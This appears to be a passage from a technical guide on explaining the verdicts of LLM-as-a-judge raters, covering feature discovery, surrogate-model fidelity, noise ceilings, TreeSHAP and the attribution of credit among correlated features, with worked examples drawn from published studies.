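Scoring the features with a different model avoids explaining a rating with itself, but the results can still depend on which model the analyst picks. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied step-by-step answers to reasoning questions. They listed 12 qualities, such as correctness and conciseness, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B score all the answers. Three of the researchers scored a random sample. The team fitted a separate decision-tree model for each source of scores and ranked the qualities with SHAP.

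The target variable was always which answer people had voted for. So the GPT-4o ranking shows which of GPT-4o's scores predict human votes, not how GPT-4o itself would choose between the answers.

These are the five most influential qualities for the 80 MT-Bench questions. A minus sign means a higher score made an answer less likely to win.

| GPT-4o's scores | Gemini's scores | OLMo's scores | People's scores |
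|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Completeness | Completeness | Correctness |
| Correctness | Correctness | Source consistency (−) | Self-consistency |
| Completeness | Informativeness | Correctness | Informativeness |
| Conciseness (−) | Conciseness | Conciseness | Completeness |
| Informativeness (−) | Arithmetic accuracy | Informativeness (−) | Source consistency (−) |

Informativeness helps an answer according to Gemini's and the people's scores, but hurts it according to GPT-4o's and OLMo's. The effect of conciseness also changes direction depending on whose scores are used. An analyst who used only GPT-4o's scores might have reported that voters dislike informative answers, the opposite of the result with Gemini's scores.

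With 80 questions, some of these differences may be chance, and the human column covers only a sample. Rankings were more similar on the larger set of 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. Correctness is the safest finding because it was in the top five for every scorer on both datasets. Li and colleagues also single out plausibility and completeness, but plausibility appears in only five of the eight top-five lists, while informativeness appears in seven. Li and colleagues recommend using several models as scorers, and a quality that matters under only one of them probably shouldn't be reported as a finding.

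### Discovering features

All of these lists depend on somebody thinking of the right features. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) object that most studies of model raters test only for biases that researchers already suspected. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the responses in 27,734 pairs. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network reduced the differences between embeddings to 32 features, and GPT-5.1 described each feature from five examples.

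When another model checked these descriptions on 100 new examples per feature, 18 of the 32 passed. Together, the 32 features predicted the verdicts only weakly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training the features to predict the verdicts raised the score to 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those features had descriptions that passed. Much of what predicted the verdicts evidently didn't fit a short description.

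Still, the method found preferences that a standard list of biases would miss. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured answers that pointed to outside resources, although Reddit users tended to rate such answers highly.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) starts from written comparisons instead. A language model reads two items and describes how they differ and which has more of each quality. A second call groups the descriptions from all the pairs into shared features. A statistical model of the comparisons then estimates a score for every item on every feature.

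The statistical model assumes that a large difference is more likely to get a mention than a small one. Let $\Delta$ be the first item's score on feature $k$ minus the second item's score. Then

$$P(\text{mention})=\sigma\bigl(\log(2\cosh\Delta)+\gamma_k\bigr),\qquad P(\text{first item named}\mid\text{mention})=\sigma(\Delta+\beta).$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\log(2\cosh\Delta)$ grows with the size of the difference, whatever its sign. The constant $\gamma_k$ measures how readily the language model mentions the feature, and $\beta$ measures any tendency of the model to favour the item it reads first.

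Suppose $\gamma_k$ is −2 and $\beta$ is 0. If two cover letters have equal scores for experience, the language model mentions experience 21% of the time. If their scores differ by 2, it mentions experience 50% of the time, and in 88% of those cases it names the letter with the higher score. So when the model doesn't mention a feature, that is evidence that the items are similar on it. After fitting the scores, the researchers drop any feature whose scores are mostly noise or poorly determined by the comparisons.

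The test used 200 artificial cover letters for a software security job at Google, with 18 planted properties such as years of experience and the prestige of past employers. The method was supposed to find 16 of these. The other two were controls, one that combined the separate skills and one, fluent prose, that was irrelevant to the job.

The method recovered all 16 planted properties, while GPT-5.4 found 13 when it read all the letters at once. Of the 21 features the method reported, 16 each tracked exactly one planted property. The method cost $3.45 and the single reading cost $0.26, but spending more on repeated scoring did not help GPT-5.4 find the three properties it missed.

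This was a favourable test, because the researchers had kept the planted properties almost unrelated to each other and limited their correlation with length. Real texts don't have these controls. On a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds, 29 discovered features identified the persuasive reply in 62.6% of pairs, while word count alone identified it in 59.3%.

Arnaudo and colleagues also used a variant of the method to audit four essay raters: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each rater compared 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 essays by English learners, and another 2,000 pairs from 100 persuasive essays. For every pair, it chose the better essay and listed the qualities on which that essay was ahead. In the statistical model, an essay's overall score is the sum of its feature scores, and a feature's importance depends on how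 widely the essays' scores on it are spread. On the persuasive essays, the importance of thesis control was similar for all four raters, at 0.94 to 1.01, but the importance of sentence control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11.

These numbers are weak evidence of what the raters reward. The raters gave the verdict first, so the qualities they named are justifications for a choice they had already made. Models can leave out of a justification something that affected their choice, as the invented date labels showed. The prompt also ruled out length as a quality, so the raters could not have named it even if the longer essay had won every time.

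The fit of the statistical model supports the same conclusion. The model predicted the verdicts well, with a squared error 72% to 85% lower than guessing. But it predicted which qualities a rater would mention only 3% to 23% better than a baseline that assumes the rater mentions each quality at a fixed rate. The overall scores are therefore much better supported than their division among features. Written comparisons are a good source of candidate features, but those features then need to be measured separately.

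### Checking the list

Before fitting a surrogate, the analyst should check that every quality in the rubric and every bias found in earlier studies has at least one feature. For chatbot answers, the features should cover at least length, formatting, order of presentation and the model that wrote each answer. After a first fit, the largest errors can suggest which features are missing. Barlier and Skrlj automated this step by showing GPT-5.4 pairs of texts that the model fitted so far had ranked in the wrong order, and asking for features that would separate them. On book reviews, three rounds of this method matched the result of 15 rounds without it, while on Stack Overflow questions it took nine rounds.

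A person or model other than the rater should score the features, without seeing the overall rating. This need not reduce accuracy much. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked about 87 attributes in separate calls and predicted verdicts about as well from a shared set of attribute scores (0.820) as from each rater's own scores (0.822). A different model may still share the rater's general impression of a text, so features computed from counts and formulas remain useful, because no impression can affect them.

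Scored features also need a reliability check, which can be as simple as scoring a sample twice. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that reliability depends heavily on which quality is being scored. For one set of conversations, models' scores for naturalness, coherence and engagingness had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.87, but those for understandability had only 0.34 to 0.53. Noise in a feature's scores usually makes that feature look less important, and a related feature with less noise can get some of the credit. Length has no noise, so it has an advantage over any quality that a model scores unreliably.

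Many of the features on a long list may overlap. When Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 propose 16 features for the persuasion forum without seeing any posts, the scores varied in only about four independent ways. The scores for 16 features from the written comparisons varied in about eight independent ways. The analyst can find most of this overlap by checking the correlations between features, then merge or drop the duplicates.

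Finally, each feature's name should match what it measures. In Hemenway and Wolfe's list of 61 essay features, "word frequency" is calculated from word length, and "response completeness" rises with the number of sentences, up to five. Li and colleagues told their models that the top of the scale meant the best answer for every feature, so a high score for "repetition" means that an answer repeats itself little. A chart of SHAP values shows only the names, so a reader who sees that "repetition" raises an answer's chances would wrongly conclude that repetitive answers do better.

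## Fitting a surrogate model and checking that it reproduces the ratings

Once every rated text has a row of feature values, the analyst can fit a surrogate that predicts the ratings from those values. SHAP then explains the surrogate's predictions, so its results apply to the rater only as far as the two agree. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore measured fidelity before they looked at the importance of any feature. The procedure has six steps:

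1. Have the rater score every item, and score at least a sample of the items several times.
2. Decide what number the surrogate should predict.
3. Set some of the items aside for testing.
4. Fit a simple surrogate and a flexible one to the other items.
5. Measure how well each surrogate predicts the target on the test items.
6. Run SHAP on the better surrogate, and report the background sample.

SHAP comes last, after the fidelity check, because its charts look just as convincing when the surrogate reproduces the ratings poorly. Such a surrogate still relies on some features more than others, and SHAP will rank them.

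### Choosing the target

The obvious target is the rating itself, averaged over the repeats if there are any. Some studies instead predict how far the rating is from a person's, or whether the two agree. An attribution of +0.2 for an answer's length has a different meaning in each case:

| Target | What +0.2 for length means |
|---|---|
| The rating | Length raises the predicted rating by 0.2 points |
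| The rating minus a person's rating | Length makes the rater 0.2 points more generous, compared with the person |
| Whether the rater and the person agree | Length raises the predicted chance of agreement by 20 percentage points |

For the last target, software for boosted trees often reports log-odds instead of percentage points, so the analyst should state the unit.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a statistical model instead of SHAP to study the gap between language models' ratings and people's. Compared with people, the language models gave lower scores to longer answers and less credit for creativity, which their instructions had not told them to value. The language models may still have rewarded length, but less than people did. For example, if 100 extra words raise people's ratings by 0.5 points and a language model's by 0.3, the language model's rating falls by 0.2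 points relative to people's. The analyst has to explain the two sets of ratings separately to find out whether length raised or lowered the language models' scores.

When the target is agreement, the attributions don't show whether the rater was too generous or too harsh. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used SHAP to explain which summaries were easy for people to rate but hard for language models. For relevance, this kind of failure was associated with a higher compression ratio, which compares the lengths of the source and the summary, and was less common for longer summaries. For fluency, longer summaries were the strongest sign of failure. Because the compression ratio depends on both lengths, the researchers describe these results as associations, not separate effects of each feature.

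*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* measured how well a group of raters agreed after a language model replaced one person in the group. Boosted trees predicted this agreement from 33 properties of the experimental set-up with an R² of 0.73, meaning that they reproduced 73% of its variation. According to SHAP, the predictions depended most on the size of the language model and the number of words and word fragments it read and wrote.

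Agreement's direct correlations with model size (0.23) and the amount of text (0.17) were weaker than the SHAP results suggested. This may be because the researchers averaged the text counts for each task, so the trees could have used a count to identify a particular task and prompt. The researchers also used ordinary cross-validation, which can put results for the same grading criterion in both the training and the test data, so the R² of 0.73 doesn't show that the trees could predict agreement on a new criterion.

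Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, chose raters by predicting which ones would agree with humans. Their system, Jury-on-Demand, uses boosted trees to predict, for each of ten language models, whether its score for a given text will be close to a human score. It then averages the scores of the models most likely to be close. When the task was to judge whether answers stuck to their sources, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single model and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten.

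Jury-on-Demand ranks features by permutation importance, although it is sometimes grouped with SHAP studies. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the items and measures how much worse the predictions become. It shows how much the trees depend on a feature, but not the direction of the effect or how much the feature contributes to any single prediction.

Answer length was one of the important features. The three language models that Li and colleagues examined closely all did worse on longer answers. But people had more often given long answers the middle score, for partly supported claims, and that score was the hardest for the models to recognise, so length may have predicted errors without causing them. The trees predicted agreement only moderately well, mostly scoring 0.63 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was good enough to improve the choice of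 raters, but it is a weak basis for explaining why the raters fail.

### Splitting the data and fitting the models

A surrogate can reproduce ratings by memorising them, so the analyst has to measure fidelity on items that were not used to fit it. This is easy to get wrong when items have repeated ratings. If 500 essays have five ratings each and the analyst puts a random fifth of the 2,500 ratings in the test set, almost every test rating will belong to an essay that was also used to fit the surrogate.

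Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, avoided this problem by keeping all the data for each summary on the same side of the split. But their dataset has several summaries of each news article, so the same article could still appear on both sides. If the conclusions are meant to apply to new articles, the analyst should hold out whole articles. For essays, this means holding out all the responses to some of the writing prompts.

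The simple surrogate is usually a linear regression, which gives each feature a single weight. The flexible one is usually built from decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to each answer, such as whether it has more than 300 words, and the results lead to a leaf that holds a prediction. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

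If the two surrogates reproduce the ratings equally well, the linear one is preferable because it is easier to explain. If the trees do much better, the ratings probably depend on thresholds or combinations of features, such as citations that affect the rating more in a long answer.

The usual measure of fidelity is R², calculated on the test items:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of the surrogate's squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared errors from guessing the average rating}}.$$

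An R² of 1 means that the surrogate predicts the ratings perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the average. R² can be negative on new items. An R² of 0.81 corresponds to a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations of the ratings, and an R² of 0.95 to 0.22.

A high R² can hide poor predictions for a small group, such as very short essays, so the analyst should also check the errors for each important group. When explaining a single rating, the analyst should check the surrogate's prediction for that essay. If the rater gave an essay a 2 and the surrogate predicts 3.4, the base value and the attributions add up to 3.4, so they don't explain the 2.

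Some analysts also shorten the feature list before running SHAP. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026), a study of questionnaire scores, kept the smallest set of features with an R² within 0.01 of the best, then refitted a random forest and computed its SHAP values. Using the test items to choose the features will make the reported fidelity too high.

### The noise ceiling

No surrogate can predict the part of a rating that changes at random from one call to the next. Let $T$ be the average rating that an item would receive over many calls, and let $E$ be the random error in a single call. The features describe the item, so they can help to predict $T$ but not $E$. If the errors in different calls are independent and equally large, the correlation between two sets of repeated ratings is

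$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}.$$

The correlation between repeated ratings of the same items is the share of the variance in a single rating that a perfect surrogate would explain. If the repeats correlate at 0.90, the highest possible R² is about 0.90. A surrogate with an R² of 0.60 then explains 0.60/0.90, or about two thirds, of the reproducible variance. The other third is due to missing features or to a surrogate that uses the existing ones badly. For a noisier rater whose repeats correlate at 0.62, the same R² of 0.60 would be close to the maximum.

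A perfect surrogate's predictions can correlate with single ratings at up to $\sqrt{0.90}$, or about 0.95. This ceiling is higher than the 0.90 correlation between the repeats because both sets of repeats contain noise, while the surrogate's predictions do not. Squaring 0.90 would give an incorrect ceiling of 0.81.

Averaging $k$ repeats raises the ceiling on R² to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between repeats. Five repeats that correlate at 0.90 give a ceiling of about 0.98. The surrogate that had an R² of 0.60 for single ratings would have about 0.65 for these averages, without having improved. Anyone reporting fidelity should therefore say whether the target was a single rating or an average.

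The ceiling is often much lower when the target is the gap between the rater and a person, because the gap contains the noise of both. Suppose the two sets of ratings each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6. The variance of the gap is then $1+1-2\times0.6=0.8$. If repeated ratings correlate at 0.90 for the rater and 0.70 for the person, noise contributes $0.1+0.3=0.4$ of that 0.8, so even a perfect surrogate would explain only half of the gap's variance.

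Only a correlation between repeated ratings can serve as the ceiling on the surrogate's fit. Nguyen and Ghose report self-consistency of 0.94 to 0.99 for ordinary scoring prompts, but they measure it as 1 minus the average difference between repeats, with scores rescaled to 0 to 1. On a five-point scale, a rater that gave every summary a 4 or a 5 at random would score 0.88 on this measure, even though its repeats would have a correlation of zero and no surrogate could predict its ratings.

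The ceiling also depends on the items. A rater's repeated ratings will correlate less on a set of similar essays than on a mixed set, because the real differences between the essays are smaller relative to the noise. The ceiling can also differ between configurations of the same rater. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* reports that when models rated responses five times, the ratings were highly consistent on average, but some combinations of model, prompt and criterion had negative agreement. The repeats should therefore use the same items, prompt and settings as the main analysis.

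Repeating identical calls also doesn't show how much the ratings depend on the prompt's wording. Li and colleagues removed the list of valid scores from a prompt that already gave the ends of the scale, and about 30% of the scores moved by one point. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point and the shifts go equally in both directions, the ratings from the two prompts would correlate at about 0.85. A surrogate fitted to the ratings from one prompt explains the rater only under that wording. If the conclusions are about the language model in general, the analyst should collect ratings under several wordings and average them.

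### Exact SHAP values for trees

With 61 features, there are about $2.3\times10^{18}$ coalitions, far too many to evaluate one by one. TreeSHAP avoids this and still computes exact Shapley values for a model made of trees. Each tree's prediction is the value in one leaf, and whether an item reaches that leaf depends only on the features on the path to it. All other features are null players for that leaf, so their Shapley values for it are zero.

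The version of SHAP that Hemenway and Wolfe used finds a coalition's payoff by combining the item with another item from the background sample. The features in the coalition keep the item's own values, and the rest take the background item's values. This ignores any correlation between the features.

For a given leaf, let $A$ be the set of features on the path for which only the explained item has a suitable value, and $B$ the set for which only the background item does. The combined item reaches the leaf when the coalition contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. If $A$ has $a$ features, $B$ has $b$ features and the leaf's value is $w$, the leaf's contribution to each feature is

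$$\phi_i=\begin{cases}\ \ w\,\dfrac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} & \text{if } i\in A,\\[2ex] -w\,\dfrac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} & \text{if } i\in B,\\[2ex] \ \ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line is the leaf's value multiplied by the probability that, in a random order, feature $i$ comes after the rest of $A$ and before all of $B$. If neither item meets the path's condition on some feature, no combination of their values can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing.

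The earlier example of a rater that rewards length and citations can be written as a tree with four leaves. Here the explained answer is long and has citations, and the background answer is short and has none:

| Leaf | Value | Length gets | Citations get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with citations | 4.0 | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| Long, without citations | 2.5 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| Short, with citations | 3.0 | −1.50 | +1.50 |
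| Short, without citations | 2.0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The totals match the Shapley values calculated earlier by averaging over the two orders. Because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can combine the results for all the trees and average them over the background items. The computation grows with the number of leaves and background items, not with the number of coalitions.

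These values are exact only for the chosen surrogate and background. They carry over any error the surrogate makes in reproducing the ratings. Hemenway and Wolfe used up to 500 randomly chosen responses from the training data as the background, which is reasonable for explaining how a response differs from a typical one.

### A worked case from school essays

Hemenway and Wolfe applied the whole procedure to about 12,700 responses for each of three writing prompts, written by American students in grades 6 and 8. Their raters were copies of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, trained on human scores, rather than prompted chatbots. Each writing prompt had one model for Expression (content, organisation and style) and one for Conventions (grammar and mechanics). Agreement between these six models and the human scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

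Hemenway and Wolfe tried four ways of predicting the DeBERTa model's score, rather than the human score, from the same 61 features. Three first reduced the features to at most ten combined scores and then used a linear regression. The fourth was a random forest of 100 trees that used the features individually.

| Surrogate | R² across the six models | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Six feature groups based on theory | 0.33–0.57 | The responses used for fitting |
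| Clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | The responses used for fitting |
| Factor analysis | 0.43–0.86 | The responses used for fitting |
| Random forest on all 61 features | 0.81–0.95 | The 20% of responses held out |

The random forest had the highest R² for all six models, even though its test was harder. If the researchers had picked the six theoretical groups because they were easy to understand, they would have explained a surrogate that missed about half of the variation.

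The comparison doesn't show why the forest did better. The forest could use thresholds and combinations, but it also had 61 separate features, while the other surrogates had a handful of averages. A linear regression on all 61 features would have helped separate these explanations, and analysts should normally include this simple surrogate.

A trained DeBERTa model gives the same text the same score every time, so the noise ceiling here is 1, and the missing 5% to 19% comes from shortcomings in the features or the forest. Surrogates may not typically reproduce the ratings of prompted chatbots this well. Those ratings include random noise and, as in the study of Arena-Hard Auto, can be hard to predict even from the chatbot's own scores for separate qualities.

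SHAP ranked "cohesion strength" first for all six models. This feature combines the number of sentences with the number of words that neighbouring sentences share. Response completeness, which also rises with the number of sentences, was consistently near the top. The rankings may therefore reflect length as much as cohesion.

The traits Expression and Conventions shared 17, 15 and 18 of their top 20 features for the three prompts. Measures of vocabulary and analysis were relatively more important for Expression, while clause length, readability and sentence control were relatively more important for Conventions.

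Hemenway and Wolfe then checked whether the important features matched the scoring rubrics. One researcher had listed in advance which features belonged to each rubric. For each model, they took the 15 features with the highest global importance and calculated what share of the total importance of those 15 came from features on the list. The share was 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

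They give three possible reasons for the low figure:

- The features for grammar and mechanics may have been too crude. They covered things like repeated full stops, missing spaces and some errors in subject–verb agreement, but there was no full grammar check.
- The researcher's list may have left out features that do belong to the Conventions rubric.
- The DeBERTa models may really have based their Conventions scores partly on broad qualities, such as cohesion and completeness.

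The important features were largely the same across the traits, so much of the contrast between the traits must come from the lists. For example, cohesion strength counted as a match for Expression but not for Conventions. The high figure for Expression is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had designed several of the combined features with the rubrics in mind.

The fidelity results somewhat limit the first reason. Even with crude grammar features, the forest reproduced at least 81% of the variation in the Conventions scores. Either the errors the features missed had little effect on those scores, or they were less common in longer and more cohesive responses, so cohesion could serve as a proxy for them. Hemenway and Wolfe are right not to call the Conventions models invalid on this evidence.

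### When the fitted model is the rater

In some systems, the trees themselves produce the rating. Nguyen and Ghose had language models answer 16 to 24 yes-or-no questions about each summary, with a separate checklist for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Boosted trees, fitted to people's average ratings of the same summaries, then turned the answers into a score from 1 to 5.

The trees produce the score themselves, so there is no fidelity to another rater to check. TreeSHAP shows exactly how each answer contributed to the score, relative to the background. The earlier checklists combined the answers by a fixed rule, under which one failed check failed the whole report, whereas the trees learn their rule from data and SHAP makes it visible.

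The quality of the scores needs checking instead. Agreement between four language models rose from 0.84 with ordinary scoring prompts to 0.96 with the checklist and trees, measured as 1 minus the average difference. This is weak evidence by itself, because trees that gave every summary the same score would reach 1. The new scores were also closer to human ratings on all four qualities, which is more convincing, but only the trees had learned from human ratings. A fairer comparison would also have adjusted the ordinary scores to fit the human ones.

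The trees may learn a rule that a person would not write, because they use whatever helped to predict human ratings and standard boosting does not require a good answer to raise the score. If SHAP shows that a "yes" to a sensible question lowered a rating, the problem may be in the trees rather than the summary.

As with the pass-or-fail checklists, SHAP can't show how the language model reached each answer. For example, a summary might lose 0.8 points because the model answered "no" when asked whether the source supported every claim. To test whether a suspected claim led to that answer, the analyst has to remove or correct the claim and ask the question again.

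## How SHAP divides credit among correlated features

Long answers tend to have more citations, more paragraphs and more of almost everything else an analyst can count. When features are correlated like this, the attributions depend on how SHAP treats an absent feature and on which surrogate model the analyst happened to fit.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

To find what a surrogate $f$ predicts from a set $S$ of known features, SHAP averages over the values of the other features. Interventional SHAP draws those values from the whole background sample, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP draws them only from items that share the known features. The two payoffs are

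$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ holds the item's own values for the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ holds random values for the rest. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two payoffs agree only when the features are independent of each other.

The simplest case where they differ has two identical features and a model that uses only one of them. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) presents this case with abstract features, but it also applies to ratings. Suppose that half of the answers have both citations and a reference list, and the other half have neither. The surrogate predicts 4.0 for answers with citations and 3.0 for answers without them, and ignores the reference list. The average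 prediction is 3.5, so the prediction for an answer with both features is 0.5 points above average.

| Known features | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Citations | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reference list | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Both | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The two payoffs differ only in the third row. In this dataset, an answer with a reference list always has citations, so the conditional payoff rises to 4.0. The interventional payoff stays at 3.5 because the surrogate ignores the list and SHAP draws the citations at random. After averaging over the two orders, interventional SHAP gives citations 0.5 and the reference list 0, while conditional SHAP gives each of them 0.25.

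The conditional result gives credit to the reference list, which the surrogate never uses. This doesn't break the null-player rule, because the rule applies to the payoffs, and knowing about the list changes the conditional payoff. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found the same effect in a regression that predicted the progress of diabetes using three of ten features. Conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

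### Surrogates that fit equally well

Interventional SHAP describes one surrogate, and other surrogates can fit the ratings just as well. For example, let $x_1$ be 1 if an answer has citations and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for the reference list. The surrogate $3 + (x_1 + x_2)/2$ also predicts 4.0 for answers with both features and 3.0 for answers with neither. With this surrogate, both methods give each feature 0.25.

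In fact, the surrogate

$$f_a(x)=3+a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$$

reproduces every rating for any value of $a$. For an answer with both features, interventional SHAP gives citations $0.5a$ and the reference list $0.5(1-a)$. If $a$ is 1, citations get all the credit, and if $a$ is 0, they get none. If $a$ is 3, citations get +1.5 and the reference list gets −1.0, as though the rater disliked reference lists.

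These surrogates disagree only about answers that have citations or a reference list but not both. The dataset has no such answers, so we cannot tell from the ratings which surrogate is right. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each feature for every value of $a$, because it uses only predictions for the kinds of answer in the data. That makes it more stable, but the result is the same whether the rater responds to citations, to reference lists or to both.

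Exact copies are rare, but a strong correlation causes almost the same problem. Suppose that word count and sentence count have a correlation of 0.95, and citation count is uncorrelated with either. All the features and the ratings are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best linear surrogate has weights of 0.3 for word count, 0.3 for sentence count and 0.4 for citation count. Moving a weight of $\delta$ from one of two features with correlation $\rho$ to the other lowers R² by $2\delta^2(1-\rho)$, so moving the whole 0.3 from word count to sentence count lowers R² by only 0.009.

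| Surrogate | Word count | Sentence count | Citations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All length weight on words | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Length weight shared | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| All length weight on sentences | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Interventional SHAP ranks word count first for the top surrogate, citations first for the middle one and sentence count first for the bottom one. With 200 test items, the random error in the difference between two of these R² values would also be about 0.009, so the fidelity check could easily give the wrong surrogate the highest score. Conditional SHAP would rank citations first for all three surrogates, because it splits the credit for length almost equally among the length features.

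The fitting method often determines which of these surrogates is chosen. The penalty in a Lasso regression tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the weights of the others to zero. An Elastic Net adds a second penalty that spreads the weight across the group. A feature may therefore rank first in a study because of the regression the analyst chose.

### Grouping, refitting and removing composites

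One remedy is to treat closely related features as a single player. If citations and the reference list are one player, that player gets 0.5 under either method, whatever the value of $a$. But the analyst can then no longer tell which of the two matters. The analyst must also decide where a group ends, and because so many features increase with length, a loose rule could put most of the feature list into one group.

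It is better to form the groups before calculating the Shapley values than to add up the shares afterwards. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a redundant feature can change the conditional attributions of all the others. In the earlier example with four ratings, length got 0.75 and citations got 1.25. If the analyst adds a feature for a reference list that always goes with citations, length gets 0.83, and citations and the list get 0.58 each. Length now ranks first, although no rating has changed. The shares for citations and the list add up to 1.17, but treating the two features as one player before the calculation restores 1.25.

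For a linear surrogate and interventional SHAP, adding the signed attributions gives the correct total for the group. When $a$ is 3, the attributions of +1.5 and −1.0 add up to 0.5. Adding their absolute values would give 2.5, which is five times the correct total.

Another remedy is to refit the surrogate many times, with different random seeds and resamples of the rated items, and report the range of each feature's importance. This needs no new calls to the rater. The ranges can still be misleadingly narrow, because an Elastic Net may split credit evenly between correlated features every time, even if the rater responds to only one of them. The analyst should therefore include fitting methods that concentrate credit as well as ones that spread it, and keep every surrogate whose fidelity is close to the best. In the example with two measures of length, each measure's weight ranges from 0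 to 0.6, while the weight of citations stays at 0.4. These ranges are too wide to rank the three features, but citations help to predict the ratings in every good surrogate.

The third remedy is to drop composites, which are features calculated from other features on the list. Word count is the number of sentences times their average length, so an answer with 20 sentences averaging 15 words must have 300 words. But if interventional SHAP holds sentence count and average length fixed and draws the word count from another answer, the surrogate may have to predict the rating of an answer with 20 sentences averaging 15 words but only 80 words in total. The surrogate was never trained on anything like this, but its prediction still affects the attributions. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with a feature that is the product of two others.

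Dropping any one of the three features solves this problem, but it can reduce the fidelity of a linear surrogate, which cannot multiply features. The composite may also be the easiest feature for readers to understand. Hemenway and Wolfe's top feature, cohesion strength, combines sentence count with shared vocabulary. Splitting the two would have shown how much of its importance came from length.

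### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in its conditional form and used the interventional form as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional form is the right definition. They treat a model as a small causal system whose inputs cause its output, regardless of what the features may cause in the outside world. Setting one input leaves the others unchanged, so the analyst should draw the others independently of it. In causal inference terms, the interventional payoff is the expected output after an intervention on the known inputs.

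This is a good argument about the model that SHAP explains, but in a study of a closed rater, that model is the surrogate. The intervention therefore changes the surrogate's numeric inputs, which the rater never receives.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) replies to both sides that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. Its example of being "true to the model" is a bank that must explain its own lending decisions. The researchers fitted a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed for their kind of model, because a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the change in the model's score when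 that feature is set to its average. The test therefore illustrates the use of interventional SHAP but is not independent evidence for it.

Their example of being "true to the data" is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs, where the model is only a means of studying the biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a Lasso regression, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking. An Elastic Net with interventional SHAP worked about as well as the Lasso with conditional SHAP, and it took seconds to fit, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

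Studying a rater through a surrogate is more like the search for genes, because the analyst isn't interested in the surrogate itself. If the analyst is choosing features to test on the rater later, spreading credit across a correlated group makes it less likely that they will miss the one that matters. It also gives credit to features the rater ignores, so credit is only a reason to test a feature.

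Some methods divide the credit using extra knowledge, such as which features cause others. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the requirement to treat equally informative features equally, and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If citations cause writers to add reference lists, citations always come first and get the whole 0.5. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much the analyst claims to know. The causal order of text features is often unclear. For example, neither word count nor sentence count causes the other.

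*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes unifying the two forms by separating the model's contribution from that of the dependencies between features. A simpler option is to report both forms. In the first example, the reference list gets 0 from one form and 0.25 from the other, so the 0.25 must come entirely from its correlation with citations.

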